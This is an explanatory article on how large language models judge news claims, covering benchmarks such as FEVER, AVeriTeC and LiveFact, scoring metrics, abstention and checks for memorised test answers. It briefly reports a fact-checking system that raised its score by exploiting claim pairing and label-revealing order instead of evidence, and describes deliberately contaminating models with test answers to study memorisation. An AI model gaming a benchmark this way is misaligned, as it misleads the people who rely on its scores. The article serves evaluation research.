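# How well large language models detect fake news, and what their verdicts owe to epistemic humility and instruction following

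## What is being asked when a language model checks a news claim?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a statement is true. Researchers first pursued it to help journalists, who check claims by hand and far more slowly than misinformation spreads. "Fake news detection" is an older and looser name for much of the same work. The software is now often a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it read a news claim and write an assessment of it. The assessment's value depends on how often it is right, whether the model avoids a firm verdict when there is little evidence, and whether it follows the instructions in the prompt.

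In the simplest form of the task, a language model receives a *claim*, usually one or two sentences long, and an *evidence set* of passages, headlines or search results. It returns a *verdict* of true, false or undecided, where undecided means that the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts the claim. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, write the task as a function, $FC(c, S) \to (l, E)$. Given a claim $c$ and a set of sentences $S$, the system must produce a label $l$ and $E$, the sentences in $S$ that justify the label. They ask for $E$ because a model can arrive at a label in several ways, and the label alone does not reveal which one it used.

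### Style, memory and evidence

One way to check a news claim is to look only at its wording, on the theory that fabricated news reads differently from reported news. This works badly for short political claims. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues collected 17,856 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and trained a small classifier on them. Given only the text of a claim, the classifier picked the right one of five truth grades 24% of the time, while answering "false" every time would be right for 29% of the whole collection. It was right 32% of the time when the input also included the speaker, the occasion and some web search results.

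A large language model can judge some claims without any evidence, because its training has left many facts in its parameters. Researchers call this memory "parametric knowledge". *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell supported claims from refuted ones without evidence. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 64% on HOVER, whose claims require combining several Wikipedia passages, and from 72% to 83% on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims. Supplying the right evidence added 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, another Wikipedia-based set, but only 1 to 8 points on ClimateFEVER, so for some well-worn claims the evidence hardly changes the score.

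A language model cannot reliably check this morning's news from memory, because its training ended months before. Relying on memory can also produce a correct verdict with a false justification. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example of a claim that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly labeled the claim "supported", but cited as evidence a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

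Judging a claim against supplied evidence is a stricter task, and it is the one that matters for breaking news. The model must base its verdict on that evidence. Deng and colleagues test whether it does by deleting the sentences the model cited and asking again. If only one sentence supports a claim about where the rock band Queen formed, deleting it should change the verdict to undecided. In the failures they show, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, keeps its verdict and cites another sentence that does not support it. Prompting a model to use the evidence therefore does not guarantee that its verdict depends on the evidence.

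A complete fact-checking system must also find the evidence, which is hard. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reviewed 20 claims by hand and found that Google searches had turned up useful evidence for nine. Many experiments give the model a fixed set of evidence so that search failures don't affect the score. The task then resembles textual entailment, an older task in which a program decides whether a given passage implies a given sentence.

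### How "undecided" became an answer

Early datasets had no label for cases where a program could not tell whether a claim was true. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a collection of 12,836 statements from PolitiFact, graded on a six-point scale from "pants on fire" to "true". PolitiFact gives the middle grade, "half true", to statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details, so the grade is a finding about the claim rather than an expression of doubt. Wang's classifiers were given only the statement and facts about the speaker and setting, without any evidence to check the claim against. The best of them reached 27.4% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common grade.

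A year later, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, labelled claims by their relation to a body of text instead of grading their truth. Their annotators took sentences from Wikipedia, altered many of them, and produced 185,445 claims. Other annotators labelled each claim supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels identified the sentences that justified the choice. They judged whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim true, or stronger reason to believe it false. "Not enough info" covers claims that no amount of material in Wikipedia could settle.

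This makes "not supported" and "contradicted" two different findings, and annotators had trouble distinguishing them. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to call the claim refuted, because the sentence does not rule out a second citizenship. They do accept that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, apparently because an island cannot belong to two archipelagos.

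AVeriTeC instead uses 4,568 claims that people had actually made, taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. It adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are true but misleading. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" would get this label if Alice has only ever run unopposed.

AVeriTeC's guidelines, unlike FEVER's, allow annotators to mark the Shakira claim refuted, because so much information about her is available that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. On this reasoning, missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. The guidelines also discuss a claim that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. The annotator found no announcement. That absence would refute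 the claim if the government normally published such announcements in English. It does not, so an untranslated announcement could exist, and the right label is "not enough evidence". Many fact-checking organisations rate a claim false merely because nothing supports it, and AVeriTeC's annotators were told to overrule those verdicts.

A model that answers "false" about Shakira is therefore wrong under FEVER's rules but right under AVeriTeC's. Any measurement of how cautious a model is depends on a choice between rules like these. Benchmarks also use different names for their labels. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from each month's news, uses "real", "fake" and "ambiguous".

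### Models, and two ways of being wrong

The models under test come in three main kinds. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so when given a claim, some headlines and a request for a verdict, it may produce a verdict or just another headline. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to carry out requests, first on example responses and then, usually, on pairs of better and worse responses or on rewards for good ones. A *reasoning model* has been further trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. These kinds are stages of training more than separate designs, as the openly documented family in *Olmo 3* (2025) shows. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the steps for its smaller version. The base model read about 6 trillion tokens (word fragments). The reasoning version, Think, then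 learned from some 2.3 million worked examples written by two other reasoning models, from about 200,000 preference pairs, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The Instruct version starts from Think's first stage, the training on worked examples, and continues on 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. Families like this let researchers compare a model with the earlier versions it was trained from, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does for several families. A comparison between two companies' products can't separate the effect of training method from their other differences.

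Xu and colleagues use the phrase *epistemic humility* for what capable models show when they recognise that a claim is not yet verifiable. An experiment can observe only behaviour, not the trait of character the phrase suggests. A model is humble in this sense if it abstains, meaning it withholds a true-or-false verdict, when the evidence is insufficient, and gives a verdict when the evidence is sufficient. A program that answers "undecided" to everything is useless and does not meet this definition, because it also abstains when the evidence is sufficient.

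A model can therefore misjudge whether the evidence settles a claim in two ways. *Overcommitment* is giving a true-or-false verdict when the evidence does not settle the claim, and *over-abstention* is answering "undecided" when it does. Calling a supported claim false is an ordinary mistake and counts as neither. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, set up conditions for observing both errors by preparing two packets of passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. One packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims, and the other contained only the unrelated passages. A model that abstains on the first packet is usually over-abstaining, and one that gives a verdict on the second is usually overcommitting. There are exceptions because 45 of the 300 claims are labelled "not enough evidence" even with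 the annotators' evidence present, and because a passage written for another claim may happen to bear on the one being checked.

A model may give no verdict because it declines the request. Such a *refusal* differs from an abstention, which is a judgement about the evidence. A model may also reach a verdict but fail at *format compliance* by stating it in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Scorers commonly count both refusals and format failures as wrong, so a model can score low for reasons that have little to do with how well it judges news.

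### Scoring ten claims

Suppose dockworkers at a port have gone on strike, and a model receives six headlines from the first morning along with ten claims. The headlines establish two of the claims, for instance that the strike began on Monday. They contradict one, that all four terminals have closed, since a headline reports two still open. The other seven they leave unsettled, among them a claim that the union timed the strike to embarrass a minister. The *answer key*, the set of labels that count as correct, thus holds two trues, one false and seven undecideds. Here is what an invented model does with them:

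| Answer key | Verdict: true | Verdict: false | Verdict: undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undecided | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the key. The matches lie on the diagonal and total 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 out of 10, so accuracy is 70%. The model overcommitted on two of the seven unsettled claims and over-abstained on one of the three settled ones.

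A *constant answer*, a program that prints "undecided" ten times without reading anything, also scores 70%. Because most of the answers in the key are "undecided", accuracy doesn't distinguish this program from the model.

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. *Precision* is the share of verdicts with a given label that were correct. The model said "true" twice and was right once, so its precision for true is 0.50. *Recall* is the share of claims deserving a label that received it. For undecided, that is five of seven, or 0.71. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so the single false claim counts as much as the seven undecided ones together.

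| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| False | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | | | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The constant answer beats the model on the undecided label and still ends far behind, since it scores nothing on the other two. (Its precision there is strictly zero divided by zero, which scorers by convention treat as zero.)

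*Coverage* is the share of claims that get a true-or-false verdict, here four of ten, or 40%. *Accuracy on decided claims* is the share of those verdicts that are right, here two of four, or 50%. The two measures should be read together, because a system could reach 100% accuracy on decided claims by deciding a single easy one, and full coverage by never abstaining. Definitions differ slightly between studies. Pavlíček and colleagues, for example, count "conflicting evidence" as a decided verdict. Measuring *calibration* requires a confidence figure as well as a label. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence.

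A model can score high accuracy on real data by always giving the same answer, because journalists mostly pick dubious claims to check. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score 62% accuracy, though its macro-F1 over the four labels would be only about 0.19. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a model with 9 billion parameters read retrieved web pages and was right on 50 of one hundred AVeriTeC claims and 39 of another hundred. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60. The ClimateFEVER results above may have a similar problem. Accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls, so the recalls that Bernardelle and colleagues report imply that roughly seven in ten of those claims counted as refuted. Always answering "refuted" would therefore score about 70%, which makes the weakest models' 72% from memory much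 weaker evidence of knowledge.

One remedy is to balance the sample. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each label, so a constant answer scores 33%, and Pavlíček and colleagues chose the claims for their main study so that the best constant answer would score 35%. The other is to report macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight and so drops when a system neglects a rare one. Prototypes of the fact-checking system in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) had an F1 near zero on conflicting evidence, the label for fewer than 7% of the training claims. Missing every such claim in the test set would lower accuracy by about six points, but it would cap macro-F1 at 0.75.

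## How does LiveFact test a model on news as it breaks?

Xu and colleagues built LiveFact to avoid two problems with fixed sets of old claims, such as LIAR or FEVER: they don't show how a model handles a story that is still developing, and newer models may have seen the answers in training. Each edition draws on one month's news, and every claim comes with three evidence sets that end on different dates. The latest set may contain enough evidence to settle a claim that nobody could judge from the earliest.

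### From headlines to claims

The first edition of LiveFact covers November 2025. Every day at midnight GMT, a program collected the trending stories in the "World" section of Google News. The researchers removed overlapping and minor stories, which left 737 events. For each event, they searched Google for related pages, sorted the results by date, and built three cumulative evidence sets, which end three days before the event's headline, on the date of the headline, and three days after it. They gathered 25,064 items, about 34 per event. They chose the three-day window because, in trials, coverage peaked within 48 to 72 hours of the headline and wider windows mostly added repetition.

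Each item contains only a page's title, source and publication date, because the researchers left out the article text to respect copyright. A model under test therefore sees a list of headlines and can't look up a detail that appears only in the body of a story.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote the 4,392 claims. For each event, it received the main headline and all the evidence, including pages published after the event. It then produced a short background note on the people and places involved, along with real, fake and ambiguous claims. In the released November file, *livefact 2025 11*, events typically have two claims of each kind, and the two "real" ones are often nearly identical. For one event, both real claims are that floods in Vietnam submerged the ancient city of Hoi An and killed at least 13 people. The full set therefore provides fewer than 4,392 independent tests.

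The LiveFact researchers reviewed every claim themselves, in at least three rounds, and replaced any they could not agree on. More than 90% passed, but some errors got through. In the November file, a background note describes Joe Biden as still leading the US government, and a claim labelled real dates the Louvre jewel robbery to July instead of October. The December file, *livefact 2025 12*, describes Donald Trump as a former president while he was in office. A "real" claim in *livefact 2026 01* has an unfilled placeholder where a date should be. A wrong detail in a "real" claim makes its label wrong, while a wrong background note may do little harm when the headlines make the facts clear.

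### Two answer keys

LiveFact has two answer keys. The *Classification* key gives a claim's final status, which is the same on all three dates. The *Inference* key gives the verdict a human expert could reach from the evidence available by a particular date. Under the Inference key, a true claim counts as ambiguous until the headlines support it.

| Answer key, November 2025 | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
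|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, all dates | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |
| Inference, three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Inference, day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Inference, three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

For example, LiveFact files a story under 19 November 2025 with the "real" claim that space debris had damaged the return capsule of three Chinese astronauts, who were waiting on their space station while Beijing prepared to launch an uncrewed replacement, Shenzhou-22, on 25 November. The right answer is always "real" under the Classification key, but under the Inference key it is "real" only once the headlines report these facts. If the headlines published by 16 November did not report them, the right Inference answer for that date is "ambiguous".

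The "fake" claim is that a leaked bulletin showed the crew had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen and that their main water-recycling unit had failed twice. The "ambiguous" claim is that China had delayed Shenzhou-22's docking by 45 minutes, officially to adjust its orbit but really to show the event on prime-time television. Such a claim about a hidden motive would normally stay ambiguous under both keys on every date, because headlines are unlikely to confirm or refute it.

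The counts imply that the keys differ on 2,225 claims three days before the headline, just over half of the total. They differ on 125 on the day itself and on 16 three days later. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore in the earliest evidence set, which for many events predates the event. To do well on that set, a model has to recognise that the headlines don't cover the claim. That ability is useful, but LiveFact does much less to test how a model handles early reports that conflict, which is a harder problem in breaking news.

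The disagreement between the keys also limits how well a model can score by following the evidence. Three days before the headline, a model that did so perfectly would match the Classification key on only 2,167 of 4,392 claims, or 49.3%. Six of the 18 models in the main comparison scored higher, up to 56%, so they must have called some claims correctly before the evidence settled them. Xu and colleagues attribute such scores to memory, bias and guesses based on how plausible a claim sounds, and warn against treating them as skill. They still include these scores in each model's overall average, so a model that always followed the evidence could not reach 100%.

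LiveFact also calculates a "reasoning gap", which is a model's Inference accuracy minus its Classification accuracy three days before the headline. It treats a large positive gap as a sign that the model recognises missing evidence. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84.2% under the Inference key and 33.5% under the Classification key, giving it a wider gap (50.7 points) than any of the 18 models. Its macro-F1 under the Inference key, though, would be only about 0.30.

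### How the prompts shape the labels

What the labels mean depends largely on the instructions that the researchers gave o4-mini. They asked for real claims that the evidence directly supports, and for fake claims "NOT supported by evidence" that contain invented details, such as false numbers or quotes. They added that a fake claim should "CONTRADICT or FABRICATE beyond" the real evidence, so a claim can be labelled fake either because the headlines contradict it or because they don't mention it.

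The February 2026 file, *livefact 2026 02*, contains both sorts. One fake claim is that the United Nations endorsed Myanmar's election, while the headlines report that the UN counted at least 170 people killed in air strikes during a "widely criticised" vote. Another cites a leaked Pentagon report that SpaceX had secretly given Russia 500 Starlink terminals in exchange for oil concessions. The headlines about SpaceX's efforts to stop Russian use of Starlink make this unlikely but do not rule it out. Under FEVER's rules, the right label for the Starlink claim would probably be "not enough info". AVeriTeC's rules leave more room to call it false, because a leak of that size would have made news.

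The reviewers evidently took the broader view, because only 8 of the 1,451 fake claims count as ambiguous under the Inference key three days after the headline. They judged that headlines alone were enough to show that nearly all the others were fake. A model that labels a claim fake only when it finds an actual contradiction will therefore lose points.

Xu and colleagues present one such case as an example of excessive caution. The claim is that a senior US diplomat demanded in private White House talks that Israel free 200 Palestinian security prisoners. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" because the coverage did not clearly corroborate the demand. Xu and colleagues mark the claim fake and write that "official minutes" in the evidence contradict it. But in the released file, the evidence for this event is 28 headlines, and headlines don't contain the minutes of private talks. GPT-5.2's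 answer looks correct by FEVER's standard.

For ambiguous claims, the researchers told o4-mini to start from verifiable facts, avoid contradicting the evidence, and add something hard to confirm. They listed five techniques for doing so:

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Imputed intent | Thailand freed 18 Cambodian soldiers specifically to create goodwill before talks in China |
| False causality | A gas leak in an Iranian port happened because Iran had diverted maintenance resources to a naval drill |
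| Subjective framing | Negotiations ended in "an atmosphere of mutual distrust" |
| Micro-events | Benjamin Netanyahu tapped his pen on the president's desk three times before requesting a pardon |
| Unfolding details | A chief executive arrived 15 minutes late to a conference |

Claims like these would be hard to verify even after more news came out. Three days before the headline, they make up about 40% of the claims marked ambiguous in the Inference key, and the rest are real or fake claims that the headlines do not yet settle. A model could do well on the manufactured claims without checking any evidence, by answering "ambiguous" whenever a claim mentions a motive or an oddly precise time.

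Fake and ambiguous claims are also hard to tell apart. Both the oxygen claim and the docking claim about the astronauts add invented details to a real story. A strict reader might call the docking claim false, since Shenzhou-22 was not due to launch until after the last evidence set closed. The reviewers rejected a claim that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had paused for exactly 12 seconds at a climate summit, because they disagreed about its wording, but they kept the claim that Netanyahu tapped his pen at "exactly 9:17am".

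Wording can also reveal a claim's label. Seven of the first ten fake claims in the November file contain "leaked", "secret", "secretly" or "confidential", while none of the real or ambiguous claims listed with them do. The prompts help explain this, because the researchers warned o4-mini against relying on anonymous sources and using words such as "quietly" and "privately" in ambiguous claims, but set no such limits on fake ones. Running the models on the claims without headlines would show how much these cues help. Xu and colleagues report no such test, although the earliest evidence set comes close to one for many events.

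### Checking for memorised answers

Xu and Yan (2025), who also co-wrote LiveFact, created an earlier evaluation framework called *TripleFact*. They define *benchmark contamination* as the presence of test questions or related context in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores because the model can recall answers instead of working them out. In their experiments, it raised scores on conventional fake news tests by up to 23%.

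LiveFact relies mainly on news too recent to be in a model's training data, which works only until developers train models on that news. The public collection lists four monthly sets, from November 2025 to February 2026, with labels. Training data gathered from the web later could include both the events and the answers.

The researchers therefore added a check called the Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier (SSA). They used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to replace the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones, so "Trump" might become "Wannetta". They made the same replacements in the claim, the background note and the headlines, and kept dates, numbers and relationships unchanged. Xu and Yan had used the same idea, changing "Pfizer" to "VaxGen". A model that reasons from the headlines should reach the same verdict with either set of names,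 but one that recalls an answer tied to the original names may not.

Two measurements go into the result. The *overturn rate* (OTR) is the share of claims on which the verdict changes after the swap. The other, $\Delta$, is the model's score on the original claims minus its score on the swapped ones. Xu and colleagues multiply them, with both written as fractions:

$$\text{SSA factor} = \Delta \times \text{OTR} \times 100$$

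To see whether the factor responds to contamination, LiveFact deliberately contaminated three models. It trained each one on a set of general instructions mixed with test material, which made up 30% of the mixture and consisted of the November claims with the final evidence set and the Classification answers. It then compared the trained models with the clean originals, averaging $\Delta$ over all twelve LiveFact scores (accuracy and macro-F1, under two keys, on three dates).

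| Model | Version | Δ, in points | Overturn rate | SSA factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Clean | 4.90 | 1.53% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-30B | Contaminated | 15.24 | 33.99% | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean | 6.56 | 2.76% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Contaminated | 14.58 | 45.72% | 6.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 1.46 | 5.31% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contaminated | 13.53 | 39.16% | 5.30 |

The factor clearly separates the two versions. Given the latest evidence, the contaminated Qwen3-30B scored 99.9% under the Classification key on the original claims and 84.8% after the swap. The contamination was heavy, with the exact answers repeated over three rounds of training, and lighter contamination might be harder to detect.

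The swap also removes only some of the advantage from contamination. On the swapped claims with the latest evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49% before the contaminated training and 83% after it. Xu and colleagues attribute the high scores that remain after the swap to general instruction tuning. But this Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, and extra general examples seem unlikely to add 34 points. The model may instead have memorised wording that the change of names left intact, or learned cues that distinguish fake claims from real ones. Either would inflate its score without raising the SSA factor.

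The figure for clean Qwen3-4B contains an error. In the contamination table, its twelve scores on the original claims differ from its row in the main results and are identical to those of Qwen3-8B-Base in the paper's comparison of training methods. The copied row averages 61.10, and Qwen3-4B's own row averages 55.46. Since the model averaged 54.54 on the swapped claims, using the correct row reduces $\Delta$ from 6.56 points to 0.92 and the SSA factor from 0.18 to about 0.03.

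The overturn rate supports this correction. If the copied row were right, Qwen3-4B's Inference accuracy on the earliest evidence would have dropped from 83% to 36% after the swap, which is impossible if fewer than 3% of its verdicts changed. The correction helps the researchers' case because it widens the difference between the clean and contaminated versions.

The overturn rate for clean Qwen3-30B has a different problem, which is that it is too low to account for the changes in accuracy. If only 1.53% of the verdicts changed, average accuracy could not have moved by more than 1.53 points, but it moved by 5 to 17 points on every combination of key and date, and by 7.9 on average. By the paper's definition, the overturn rate must be at least 7.9%, which puts the SSA factor at 0.39 or more instead of 0.08, still far below the contaminated model's 5.18. The biggest change was a rise in Inference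 accuracy on the earliest evidence, from 65% to 82%, while Classification accuracy fell. This suggests that the model withheld more verdicts when it did not recognise the names. Because $\Delta$ averages rises and falls together, the improvement hid part of the model's sensitivity to names.

### One set of verdicts or two?

The meaning of the reasoning gap depends on what the researchers asked the models. If they used a different prompt for each mode, the gap could show how a model behaves when the instructions allow it to abstain. If they collected one set of verdicts and marked it against both keys, the gap would not show a change in the model's behaviour.

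Xu and colleagues' description of LiveFact's two modes suggests a separate prompt for each, but other details in the paper point to a single prompt. They write that Classification mode forces a model to choose between real and fake, while Inference mode lets it judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Yet a third of the claims are ambiguous under the Classification key, and a model limited to real or fake could not get those right. They also describe one standard prompt template, and a sample in the paper offers all three labels. Their accuracy formula compares a single verdict per claim and date with the answer in either key.

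The scores are also consistent with a single set of verdicts graded against both keys. In the December 2025 edition, which has 4,222 claims, both keys have the same label counts three days after the headline: 1,404 real, 1,406 fake and 1,412 ambiguous. On that date, all eight models tested have identical accuracy and macro-F1 in both modes, to two decimal places. Two different prompts would almost certainly have changed at least a few verdicts. In November, the keys differ on 16 claims three days after the headline, which could change accuracy by at most 0.36 points, and none of the 18 models differs in accuracy between the modes by more than 0.32 points.

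The contamination experiment is an exception. On the swapped claims, the three contaminated models scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher in Inference mode than in Classification mode three days after the headline. If both modes scored the same verdicts, the 16 labels that differ between them couldn't produce that gap. The researchers mention six runs, which would fit three dates in two modes, so they may have used a separate prompt for each mode or changed something else between runs.

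The main results are best read as one set of verdicts scored twice, but confirming this would require the exact prompts for each run. The released monthly files include no evaluation prompt, their README files are empty, and they give only one label per claim, so outsiders cannot recompute the Inference scores from them either.

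## How accurate are the verdicts when evidence is supplied?

LiveFact's two answer keys already agree on 97% of claims on the day of the headline, so the choice of key hardly changes how well a model scores once the news is out. The table gives the scores Xu and colleagues report under the Inference key for the 15 instruction-tuned and reasoning models in their main comparison. The headlines settle about two-thirds of the claims on both dates, and the right answer for the rest is "ambiguous".

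| Model | Accuracy, headline day | Macro-F1, headline day | Accuracy, three days after | Macro-F1, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 79.5 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.9 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
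| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.7 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.3 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.6 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 36.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 | 16.9 |

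The best models judge about four claims in five correctly. Three more days of headlines raise accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the right answer changes for only about a hundred claims between the two dates.

Xu and colleagues rank Qwen3-235B first and conclude that open models now match or outperform the best proprietary ones. "Match" is the safer word because, three days after the headline, Qwen3-235B leads GPT-5.1 by about 50 claims out of 4,392, many of which are near-duplicates, and GPT-5.1 is very slightly ahead on macro-F1.

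### Missing answers

GPT-5.1's macro-F1 is higher than its accuracy, which is a sign that some of its answers are missing. When three labels are almost equally common, accuracy is nearly the same as average recall. A claim that gets no readable verdict lowers recall but leaves precision alone, so a model that often fails to answer ends up with a macro-F1 above its accuracy. If precision and recall are roughly equal across the labels, recall divided by precision is the share of claims answered, and the formula for F1 then gives

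$$\text{share answered} \approx \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{macro-F1}} - 1$$

Three days after the headline, the estimated share of claims answered is about 97% for GPT-5.1, 94% for GPT-5.2, 92% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 83% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The estimate for GPT-5.2 fits a direct count by Xu and colleagues, who found that it returned an empty reply to 6% of the fake claims on the headline day. Kimi probably left claims unanswered because its long chain of thought used up the 1,024 tokens the researchers allowed. By this estimate, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were right on about 83% and 82% of the claims they answered, level with Qwen3-235B, although the claims they skipped may have been harder than average.

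Llama 3.3 70B has the opposite pattern. Its macro-F1 is more than 5 points below its accuracy, so it probably predicts one of the labels too rarely.

Xu and colleagues' scores give little support to their further suggestion that a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its parameters for each token, suits fake news detection particularly well. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both have that design and are many times larger than Qwen3-32B, which doesn't have it, yet they score lower even after a correction for missing answers. Price is also a poor guide to accuracy. Running Qwen3-30B on all three evidence sets cost $0.64, against $9.27 for GPT-5.2, and their accuracy on the last set was within a point of each other.

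Xu and colleagues tested eight open models on the December 2025 edition, and the results were much the same as in November. Qwen3-235B again came first, with 80.5% three days after the headline, and six of the other seven scored within 3 points of their November accuracy. The exception, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 63.8% to 74.5%. Its macro-F1 was below its accuracy this time, which suggests that fewer of its answers were missing, but by the estimate above that would explain only about half of the rise.

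### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newest one in Xu and colleagues' results is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The later monthly files, *livefact 2026 01* and *livefact 2026 02*, contain claims, headlines and labels but no model scores. Other tests from 2026 cover newer models on related tasks, with mixed results.

*SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combines several models to check scientific claims. Adding the two best single models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, raised its score on the development data from 93.5 to 96.2. The system then placed first or tied for first in all four categories of a blind competition. Some of its score came from exploiting the fact that the claims came in pairs, rather than from the evidence. Its builders also found and corrected for a worse flaw in the released data, where the order of the claims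 revealed their labels.

*Beyond Verdicts* (2026), which also used scientific claims, compared the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B with that of human fact-checkers. Claude's reasoning passed the study's checks most often, at 87%, but Claude predicted the verdicts poorly. Reasoning that looks sound is therefore weak evidence that a model's verdict is right.

*GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard, kept by the company Vectara, that measures how often models summarising a supplied document add something it does not support. Staying within a given text is close to what LiveFact requires, and newer models are not reliably better at it on Vectara's measure. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did worse than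 the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.1% against 7.0%).

A current model would probably still beat 82% on LiveFact. It is uncertain how much higher it could score, because a careful reader might dispute some of the "fake" and "ambiguous" labels, and a correct verdict gets no credit when the label is wrong.

### Looking up the answer

LiveFact's claims are recent and machine-written, whereas DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used real statements by politicians and social media users in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024 and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 of its claims. They also ran the cheaper models on a sample twice that size, with nearly identical results. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six grades, from "true" to "pants on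 fire", or answer "not enough information".

Every model received the claim and the name of whoever made it. In one condition it received nothing else, although models with web search could search the web. In the other, the prompt also contained the most similar entries from a database of 24,451 GPT-3.5 summaries of PolitiFact articles. Using three, six or nine summaries made little difference with the standard models, so the researchers used six for the rest. The table gives macro-F1 over the six grades for most of the models.

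| Model | Type | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Standard | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | Standard | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
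| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

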